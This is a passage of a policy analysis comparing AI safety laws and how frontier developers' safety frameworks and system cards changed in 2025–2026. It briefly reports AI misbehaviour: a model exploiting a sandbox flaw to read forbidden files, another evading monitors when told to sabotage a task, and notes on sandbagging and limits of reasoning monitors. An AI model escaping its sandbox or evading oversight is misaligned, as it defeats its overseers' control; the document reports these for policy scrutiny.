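It is harder to say how strongly the law pushes companies in this direction. The maximum fine is small for a company of this size, though a lawsuit by the attorney general would cost it more than the fine. Taking a number out of a draft takes almost no effort, so even a weak incentive could be enough. But a company that can't keep a promise may replace it before the deadline and publish its reasons, which makes specific promises less risky.

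According to METR, the EU Code asks signatories to bring in independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one, and at least every six months afterwards for their most capable models. A signatory may therefore have to test every six months under EU rules. If it repeats that interval in its Californian framework, it risks a second penalty for missing the same test. Leaving the interval out would not change its European duty, but it would make the public text vaguer than what the company is obliged to do.

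Companies can still stay silent outside the required documents. The LessWrong discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the argument that the law's ban on false statements gives companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk at all in interviews or on their websites. The worry is reasonable for optional remarks. The good-faith exception should protect an employee who gives an honest and considered opinion, but a company lawyer may still prefer that the employee say nothing.

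### Demands for detail and verification

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how a company "approaches" the ten subjects. New York's legislature changed this wording in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them. METR concludes that RAISE requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 does.

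The natural reading is that New York requires more detail than California, but this rests on the words "in detail", which the act doesn't define. The ten subjects are the same in both laws. "We aim to test regularly, as appropriate" would be harder to defend in New York, since it lacks details such as an interval, a method or a responsible person. Much depends on a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules to implement the act and consider additional publication requirements. Illinois passed its law after New York had settled on "in detail", but returned to California's wording, "approaches".

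Critics complain that SB 53 lacks verification, and they are largely right. It requires no audit and doesn't give the state a power like the Commission's to inspect models. A large developer must disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in its assessments, but it doesn't have to involve any. The act protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report violations to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Otherwise enforcement depends heavily on incident reports and on outsiders comparing what a company promised with what it later published, which they can do only where the promise was specific enough to check.

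*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must be audited every year by a hired auditor with no financial interest in the company. The auditor sees unredacted versions of the published documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied, noting any material deviations. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

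METR points out that this is an audit of procedure. The auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. An auditor could quickly check a promise to test every six months against the company's records, but a promise to test "regularly, as appropriate" leaves almost nothing to check. The audits could therefore make vague wording more attractive to companies, unless auditors count the vagueness itself as a failure to comply.

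## Changes to company safety frameworks during 2025

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI issued nine versions of their safety frameworks in 2025. Six came out before the EU's duties for model providers began on 2 August, so only the other three can show how these companies wrote once a disclosure law applied to them.

| Date | Document | Distance from the legal dates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Meta, version 1.1 | Six months before the EU duties |
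| 4 February | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Six months before the EU duties |
| 20 February | xAI, draft | Over five months before the EU duties |
| 31 March | Anthropic, version 2.1 | Four months before the EU duties |
| 15 April | OpenAI, version 2 | Three and a half months before the EU duties |
| 14 May | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Eleven weeks before the EU duties |
| 20 August | xAI, first final version | 18 days after the EU duties began, over four months before SB 53 took effect |
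| 22 September | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Seven weeks after the EU duties began, one week before the signing of SB 53 |
| 31 December | xAI, renamed framework | One day before SB 53 took effect |

Companies published the February frameworks to meet an older deadline, as signatories of the Seoul commitments had promised frameworks by that month's summit in France. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December, so the start of the EU duties prompted no other company to publish one. This is unsurprising, since the EU Code requires companies to publish so little.

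### Revisions before the EU duties began

Critics of Google DeepMind's first framework had complained that it did not oblige the company to do anything in particular when a model reached a Critical Capability Level. Version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) largely fixed this. It recommends a level of security for each misuse threshold, on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. A model that reaches a threshold can go on general release only after a governance body accepts its safety case, a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the risks far enough.

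The same revision replaced the testing schedule with an intention to test "regularly". Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", a condition that applied to the whole document.

Meta's framework has no earlier version to compare it with. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) dates it to 3 February, the day Meta announced its approach. In the text METR reproduces, Meta says it "will stop development" of a model that reaches the critical threshold if it can't mitigate the risk. But the threshold is narrow, because a model reaches it only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks Meta describes, such as a small group with modest skills reliably carrying out complex laboratory work. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model presumably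 wouldn't reach the threshold. Meta kept this framework for the rest of the year. A later version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, added loss of control to the chemical, biological and cyber risks it covers.

OpenAI changed its framework more than the other two companies did. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not possible with older tools, such as those of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

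Several of OpenAI's new thresholds are specific. A model reaches High for biological weapons if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches High for self-improvement if it is as useful to OpenAI as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One way to reach Critical for self-improvement is to produce a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model.

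OpenAI's procedure is also more detailed. Staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI noted that the two reports parallel Anthropic's policy and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for tracking risks, so companies were copying useful detail from each other before any law required it.

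However, the rule for releasing a model became harder to check. The 2023 beta allowed release only at "medium" risk or below, whereas version 2 lets OpenAI deploy a model rated High once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI doesn't say how much assurance this takes, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about deployment. The promise to halt development at Critical is much firmer, although OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached that level.

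OpenAI also removed persuasion from this framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. Nuclear and radiological weapons moved to a new list of "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but does not track as closely. The list also includes sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) and attempts by a model to undermine its safeguards. Counting topics would therefore show coverage rising, even though fewer topics now trigger safeguards directly.

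European rules are a poor explanation for OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework. Fortune (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament were worried because the latest draft of the EU Code had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. OpenAI and the drafters were both giving these risks less weight that April, but the final Code of July made harmful manipulation one of its four specified risks.

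### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's new competitor clause also drew criticism, Fortune reported. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

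This clause is narrower than the exception in Anthropic's 2024 footnote because it applies only after a rival has released a model. OpenAI also promoted it in its announcement as one of the update's improvements.

The conditions still give OpenAI considerable discretion. Once a rival has released a dangerous model with no safeguards, a second such model may add little to the total risk, so OpenAI could relax its requirements considerably and still meet the third condition. The fourth sets a minimum, but that minimum could be very low if it depends on the rival's safeguards. Public acknowledgement is the condition outsiders could check most easily.

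### Anthropic's two small revisions

Anthropic's version 2.1 mostly added detail. Anthropic introduced a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its AI-research threshold in two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress, and said more about the safeguards each would need. It promised to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

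Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed one footnote, which narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard sets out which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From 14 May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee acting alone. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 safeguards.

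Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and logged it publicly, but the timing matters because the company narrowed the standard just before it first had to meet it. Staff may have found that the original wording required more than anyone had intended, or they may have been unable to meet it in time. The reason isn't clear from the log. Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024 had included an insider-threat programme, so its actual protections may have gone beyond the narrower promise. A search for vague words or weaker verbs would have missed the revision, because Anthropic changed only the list of attackers.

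### xAI's move from draft to final text

In February, xAI (2025) published a document it labelled a first draft, which covered only models not yet in development. The company planned to update it within three months but took six. The final text, dated 20 August (xAI, 2025), uses weaker verbs but gives firmer numbers.

| Subject | February draft | August text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attempts to break the safeguards | xAI "will" use internal and qualified external red teams | No such commitment |
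| Imminent threat of serious harm | "would immediately notify" law enforcement | "may notify" it, if xAI thinks this warranted |
| A system that makes catastrophe more likely | "would temporarily fully shut down" the system | "may temporarily fully shut down" the system |
| After an incident | "would perform a post-mortem" | "may perform a post-mortem" |
| Role of benchmarks | Safeguards adequate "only if" results are within thresholds | The need for some safeguards "may depend" on results |
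| People responsible | A risk owner each for mass-destruction weapons, cyber and loss of control | Risk owners, with no areas named |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Example limits on public benchmarks | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries |
| Honesty | Example limit: lies in under 50% of cases | Lies in fewer than 1 in 2 cases |
| Protection against theft | "intend to implement" suitable security | "has implemented" suitable security |

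SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* tabulated the red-team change and the move to "may", and lowered several of xAI's scores because of them. But the February draft was less firm than it looks, because it introduced its emergency measures as steps xAI would "potentially" take.

Changing "will" to "may" did not always weaken the text. In February, xAI wrote that it "will allow" its model, Grok, to answer dangerous requests from some vetted users, such as safety auditors. In August, it wrote that it "may selectively allow" this, which gives it more room to refuse, though it also added large business customers to its examples of trusted users.

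There was good reason to replace the draft's numbers. They were placeholders, written as "X%" with an example beside each, and models had already exceeded several of the examples. xAI suggested a limit of 65% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, but its table listed GPT-4 at 82.2%. The example for practical virology was 15%, when the best models scored 35.4%, and the example for hacking challenges was 30%, when the leading result was 35%. To stay within such limits, xAI would have had to make Grok fail or refuse questions that existing models could answer.

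The August measure tests safeguards more directly, because it counts how often the model answers questions it should refuse. But xAI built the question set internally with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, so outsiders have to rely on xAI's own result. They could have run most of the draft's tests themselves.

xAI may have dropped the draft's example thresholds for cyberattacks because its own model exceeded them. As SaferAI points out, Grok 4 came out in July 2025 with cyber capabilities above those thresholds, and the August text has none for cyberattacks. xAI instead cites outside assessments that its models remain less able than a human professional, and relies on training and instructing the models to refuse. The timing is weak evidence of xAI's motive, because rival models had passed the draft's hacking threshold before xAI proposed it. Still, xAI could have replaced a badly chosen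 threshold with a better one, as it did for biology.

The honesty threshold is specific but nearly useless. It uses MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie, and a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, argues that the benchmark "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The February draft had also proposed limits on how strongly a model values power and resists correction. xAI dropped those limits, which were also only examples but were more relevant to loss of control.

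Most of the other detail that xAI added describes its current practice. xAI lists five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which its filters block help, and names the organisations that helped identify them, including SecureBio and RAND. It also claims to have "implemented" security good enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing, where it had previously stated an intention. SB 53's ban on false statements covers factual claims of this kind.

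On 31 December, xAI (2025) replaced this text with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", a title close to SB 53's term for the document. The new framework kept the August version's way of sorting risky model behaviour but added references to a US government standard on AI risk, to an international standard on AI management and to industry practice. These references address the first of the ten subjects that SB 53 requires a framework to cover, and few other passages written in 2025 match a legal requirement so closely.

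### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) grew from nine pages to 16 in its September revision. The new version covers more subjects and more stages of a model's lifecycle, but its thresholds contain fewer details that a reader could check.

| Subject | Version 2.0, February | Version 3.0, September |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | Significant help to a poorly resourced attacker with "dual-use scientific protocols", making mass casualties substantially easier to cause | "Uplift in reference scenarios" for attackers with low to medium resources, adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
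| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds, one of them a tenfold cut in an attacker's costs compared with 2024 | One threshold: "sufficient uplift" to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Faster AI research | A model "can or has" accelerated progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | A model "has" accelerated progress substantially from "historical rates" |
| Automated AI research | The whole research pipeline, at a competitive cost | The work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
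| Who reviews | Bodies "such as" three named councils | The "appropriate governance function" |
| Safety case after release | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| If safeguards fall short | The response "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold | No such sentence |
| Releases needing prior approval | Public releases without significant restrictions | All external releases, plus large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research |
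| Revising the framework | "Periodically" | At least once a year |

SaferAI's table includes most of the losses. The "2x" was an example, but readers could tell from it roughly how large an acceleration Google DeepMind had in mind, and the dates 2020–2024 fixed the comparison period. Under the wording "historical rates", the company could let the baseline rise as AI research speeds up.

Google DeepMind also removed the word "can" from the same threshold, a change SaferAI's table doesn't mention. In February a model met the threshold if it was able to accelerate research, but under the September wording it qualifies only after someone has used it to do so. Google DeepMind still sets earlier alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model gets that far.

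The old figure was hard to apply, which is an argument for removing it. As with Anthropic's later threshold, it was unclear exactly what had to double. The cyber threshold also required an estimate of what an attack would have cost with the tools of 2024. Despite these problems, the company could have kept the figures and explained how it would measure them.

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. This may be true of the definitions staff use. Google DeepMind says it has developed specific scenarios for each risk, and the new biological threshold refers to "reference scenarios". But the framework doesn't set out these scenarios, and the threshold became less precise for public readers.

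Removing the names of the three councils is a smaller change than it seems, because the earlier text introduced them with "such as" and never tied a decision to any of them. The company did drop one firm promise, that the AGI Safety Council "will periodically review" how it implements the framework. The deleted sentence on holding back a model had said only that the company "may" do so. In December, METR still counted Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development, probably because version 3.0 defines when a model's risk is acceptable "for further development".

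SaferAI is partly mistaken about how Google DeepMind's framework treats competitors. It says version 3.0 allows "marginal risk increases relative to competitors to justify deployment decisions" and version 2.0 has no such provision. The quoted words don't appear in version 3.0, although the idea does. Google DeepMind wrote that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". But version 2.0 already let the company lower its recommended security levels if other widely available models had similar capabilities and had not demonstrably contributed to severe harm. The September revision extended comparison with competitors to the safeguards on released models. It also deleted a broader exception, a sentence that made adoption of the protocols depend on other developers.

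Google DeepMind made two substantial additions to its framework. It created a threshold, which it labelled exploratory, for harmful manipulation, covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also required an approved safety case before large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research, partly because such a model might act against its operators' wishes while helping to build its successors.

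The separate section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, became weaker. In February Google DeepMind said it believed that automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning "is an effective mitigation" at the first warning level. In September it called such monitoring "one possible mitigation", in a section meant to be "illustrative only". The softer wording may be more accurate, since this monitoring stops working once a model can reason in ways the monitor can't detect. The company also dropped its advice that developers test these safeguards as though the model were trying to defeat them.

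European law probably influenced version 3.0. Google signed the Code's safety chapter, and the new threshold for manipulation covers one of the Code's four specified risks that the framework had previously left out. Version 3.0 also commits Google DeepMind to assess whether the framework is appropriate for managing "systemic risk", a term from the AI Act that version 2.0 did not use. It replaces a detailed list of monitoring sources with "post-market monitoring", a standard phrase in EU product law. SaferAI correctly counted this change as a loss of specificity.

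The Code would not have required the vaguer thresholds, though. METR quotes the Code as requiring signatories to define risk tiers that "are measurable", and "additional expected harm at severe scale" is harder to measure than a tenfold fall in costs. Google may have given the AI Office a fuller text with measurable tiers, but outsiders can't confirm that.

### Limits of the SaferAI comparisons

SaferAI compared versions only for xAI and Google DeepMind, because they revised their frameworks while its researchers were scoring them. Its tables therefore omit OpenAI's version 2 and Anthropic's footnote on insiders. The tables also list only changes that lowered a score, so they leave out Google DeepMind's wider approval rule and xAI's new limit on dangerous answers. They are a useful record of what was lost, but they can't show whether a framework became weaker overall.

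SaferAI warns that a company might strengthen its internal process while simplifying the public document, or find that an earlier commitment was poorly calibrated. It also scores whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a limit as lax as xAI's on lying can earn credit. It advises companies to publish a log explaining each change, and Anthropic and OpenAI include one in their frameworks. Google DeepMind listed only the dates of earlier versions in version 3.0, although it had explained in a footnote to version 2.0 why it dropped autonomy as a separate risk.

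Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks after the EU duties began, but in different ways. Google DeepMind's revision fits the prediction that a cautious company will cover more subjects in less exact terms. xAI set more exact limits but promised less. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed the same Code, did not change their voluntary frameworks in the second half of the year. This evidence is too limited and too mixed to show that the EU duties made frameworks vaguer.

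The ratings below compare each framework with the company's previous version. Coverage includes the risks a framework lists and the attackers and model uses it addresses. The ratings exclude xAI's December framework because it belongs with those that companies wrote for SB 53.

| Revision | Specificity | Commitment strength | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 1.1, February | No earlier version | No earlier version | No earlier version |
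| Google DeepMind 1.0 to 2.0, February | Up: a security level for each misuse threshold, despite the lost testing schedule | Up: safety case needed before general release | Up: deceptive models added |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.1, March | Up: AI-research threshold split in two | Up: promise to re-evaluate thresholds | Up: help to state weapons programmes |
| OpenAI beta to version 2, April | Up: thresholds and reports | Down: "sufficiently minimize" and the competitor clause | Up by number of topics, though persuasion left |
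| Anthropic 2.1 to 2.2, May | Unchanged | Unchanged | Down: more insiders excluded |
| xAI draft to final, August | Up: two actual limits and five blocked steps | Down: "will" and "would" became "may" | Unchanged: sycophancy added, power-seeking dropped |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, September | Down: figures and named councils removed | Unchanged on balance: stricter before release, looser afterwards | Up: manipulation and internal use |

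## System cards from 2025 to 2026

In spring and summer 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each launched a model without a system card. By September 2026, Anthropic's card ran to about 210 pages, although the part on chemical and biological weapons was no longer than it had been in May 2025.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. Two weeks later, it had still not published a model card, a type of document Google researchers had helped to invent in a 2019 paper. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that critics saw this as a breach of Google's promises to the US government and at the Seoul summit. Google told them that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google's Tulsee Doshi told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental", according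 to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*.

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, three weeks after the model's launch. In it, the company promised a detailed technical report once the models were generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the April document "meager" and "worrisome". The fuller report followed on 27 June, three months after customers had started using the model. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that sixty British lawmakers wrote an open letter about the delay that August, accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments.

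OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and planned no system card for it. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). But it beat some of OpenAI's existing models, particularly at programming, and only OpenAI decided which of its models counted as frontier. Two days after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI published a system card for its reasoning model o3.

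xAI released Grok 4 that July without a card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it was "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why xAI published no results. Futurism also quoted Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, who argued that Google and OpenAI had at least tested their models and documented the findings.

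The companies themselves labeled their products "experimental" or "not a frontier model," so outsiders had little basis for disputing the labels. SB 53 has since replaced the second label with a computing threshold and set a deadline for model reports.

A late card is therefore more serious now than it was for Google. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI, xAI's new trading name, launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July 2026 without a card. SpaceXAI does have a card for Grok 4.5, so either it was published late or Park missed it.

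### Scoring the cards of spring 2025

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The researchers drew up its 28-item checklist after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its items include the number of questions in a test, who graded the answers, which safeguards were active, how human experts scored and what result would have changed the conclusion. A company may leave out sensitive details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the card. The checklist measures only the quality of the reporting, so a useless test would still score well if it were fully reported.

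In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to OpenAI's o3 report, Anthropic's Claude 4 report and Google's June report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met 11 of 23 on its best test, and Google's met 5 of 19.

Some of the gaps changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the test's developer, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that OpenAI's card did not show.

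Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the published scores of human experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Google reported statistical uncertainty better than the other two companies, because only its report gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test.

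None of the three companies printed a sample question, fully described how it had prompted and equipped the model, or said what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The last omission matters most for judging a release decision, because readers can check that the results fit the conclusion but can't tell whether any result would have contradicted it.

These scores are useful but narrow. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were already among the most detailed. They also excluded expert red-teaming and trials with human participants, so Anthropic got no credit for the most informative experiment in its card. Their "overall impression" was that reporting had become more detailed over time, but they scored only three reports, all from one spring, which can't show a trend.

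### Anthropic's cards of May 2025 and September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out ten weeks before the EU duties began. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers a single model that the company offers with two levels of safeguards.

| | May 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 124 pages | About 210 pages |
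| Severe risks | Biological weapons, autonomy and cyberattacks; government partners assessed chemical, nuclear and radiological risks | Chemical and biological weapons, autonomy, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
| Outside partners named | Include Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science | Include those three, Dyno Therapeutics, Frontier Design Group and METR |
| Sample sizes | 8–10 people per group in a weapons-planning trial | 57 people in an RNA-design comparison, and eight attempts per model |
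| Human comparison | People with internet access only; virology experts | Specialists in RNA design; virology experts |
| Who judged the risk level | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "We" |

The clearest evidence in the 2025 card comes from a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic judged it too close and applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards anyway. Readers could compare the result with the limit and see that Anthropic had been more cautious than the limit required.

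The 2026 card has no equivalent. Anthropic lists "uplift trials" among its methods for chemical and biological risks, but the results include no group that worked without the model. In the closest exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that the model helped substantially, but it doesn't give readers a figure to compare with a limit.

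Anthropic also changed how it uses some test scores. In 2025, a score above 80% on a long virology task was a "rule-in threshold" for ASL-3. In 2026, the same score was one of several "benchmarks of notable capability", and Claude Mythos 5.1 exceeded it on both such tasks, with 81% and 87%. Another threshold became much harder to reach, on a test of whether a model can design virus DNA that evades screening by companies that make DNA to order. In 2025, a model reached the threshold if it fully succeeded for one pathogen against multiple screening methods. In 2026, even the lower of two levels of concern required success for all ten pathogens. Mythos 5.1 succeeded for one, so it might have met the 2025 threshold, depending on how many screening methods its design evaded.

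Anthropic sensibly distrusts the DNA test because a high score may not mean the virus would work, and it plans to stop using the test. The change did not affect safeguards, because the company already assumes that its strongest models can help people with basic training make known weapons. Still, the 2026 card contains about as many numbers as the 2025 card, but fewer of them affect any decision, which a reader searching the cards for numbers could easily miss.

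Anthropic explains its judgment on novel weapons at some length. Mythos 5.1 exceeded a benchmark on both automated tests for this risk, but the company calls such tests "necessary but insufficient" and relied more on experts who had worked with the model. They found that it rarely had original ideas, went along with weak questions, sometimes misrepresented published findings and drew up laboratory plans that ignored stated limits. These observations are specific and relevant to whether a model could replace a rare specialist. But Anthropic doesn't say how much better the ratings would have had to be for the model to cross the threshold. Reed and colleagues found the same omission in all three reports from 2025.

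Anthropic comes closer to stating what evidence would change its conclusion on AI research. It would expect a model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85% on CoBench, an internal test of diagnosing engineering problems that its staff once solved. It also looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, but it has redacted many of the indicators behind its finding that no such doubling has occurred. The main reason it gives is that staff used Mythos 5.1 every day and found that it was not close to replacing them, though it quotes no examples.

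Anthropic published METR's independent findings on this subject in METR's own words. METR had access to the model for ten business days, saw its scores on 212 benchmarks, received answers to a questionnaire and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. It thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But it also saw signs that some relevant skills had improved faster than the trend, and it suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model sped them up. METR said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold.

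Detail about who takes part in decisions became scarcer. In 2025 Anthropic described how an internal team wrote a capabilities report, a second team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The corresponding passage in 2026 covers the types of evidence and the documents they go into, but not who weighs the evidence or who can object.

### Where the extra pages went

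Anthropic's September 2026 system card is about 70% longer than its May 2025 card. The contents pages of the two cards show which subjects account for the added length.

| Subject | Pages, May 2025 | Pages, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and similar weapons | 16 | 16 |
| Autonomy and AI research | 12 | 12 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 14 |
| Harmful requests, bias and safety of agents | 11 | 31 |
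| Alignment, including cheating on tasks | 43 | 49 |
| Welfare of the model | 22 | 27 |
| General capabilities | No chapter | 40 |

Nearly half the growth is a chapter on what the model does well, from programming to office work, which is useful to customers but has little to do with catastrophic risk. Most of the rest is there because the products now act on their own, so they need more tests and produce more incidents. The card reports, for example, that a partner doing outside testing saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. The 2026 card would probably have been much longer even without any new law.

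System cards had also been getting longer before the EU duties began. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, noted that the Claude 4 card was nearly three times as long as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card from three months earlier. Length has since fallen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, was 319 pages long, about 50% longer than its successor in September. The drop in length overstates any cut in disclosure, because the September card refers readers to the August risk report for much of its argument about misalignment and lists only what has changed.

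Very long cards may also get less scrutiny. The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by someone who reads these cards regularly, skipped parts of the June card because at 319 pages "you have to say 'okay sure'". Even people who read the whole card can't check everything in it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some of those results depended on internal testing software, very large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. Simula added that this is common across the industry.

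System cards are better judged by whether a reader can follow the argument than by their length. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi proposes tracing each measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. By that standard, the two-page account of the 2025 weapons-planning trial is better than many longer chapters published since.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

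OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September as a web page, so its length is hard to compare with that of the o3 card. It opens with seven main findings, some of them unfavorable. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, this means that with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to sabotage a task.

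The figures are more informative than those in much of the o3 card. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Half of those prompts came from an attacker that played no part in training. A simulation of misaligned behaviour used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran its own attacks. However, most of the comparisons in these safety tests are with earlier OpenAI models, so they show that Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol but not that it is safe enough.

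It is much less clear how OpenAI handled the model internally. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In the card, OpenAI writes that it determined Astra "might reach" Critical, strengthened its controls, and paused any work that didn't meet them. The passage leaves out the dates, how much work stopped, and who made the decision, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI kept its promise or came close to breaking it.

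OpenAI also keeps a dated log of changes to the card, with entries on three days in the four weeks after publication. One entry corrects health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, and another adds caveats about how far the alignment results generalise. SB 53 gives companies a reason to correct false statements quickly, but it can't fully explain such logs, since Anthropic was already correcting its Claude 4 card in July 2025.

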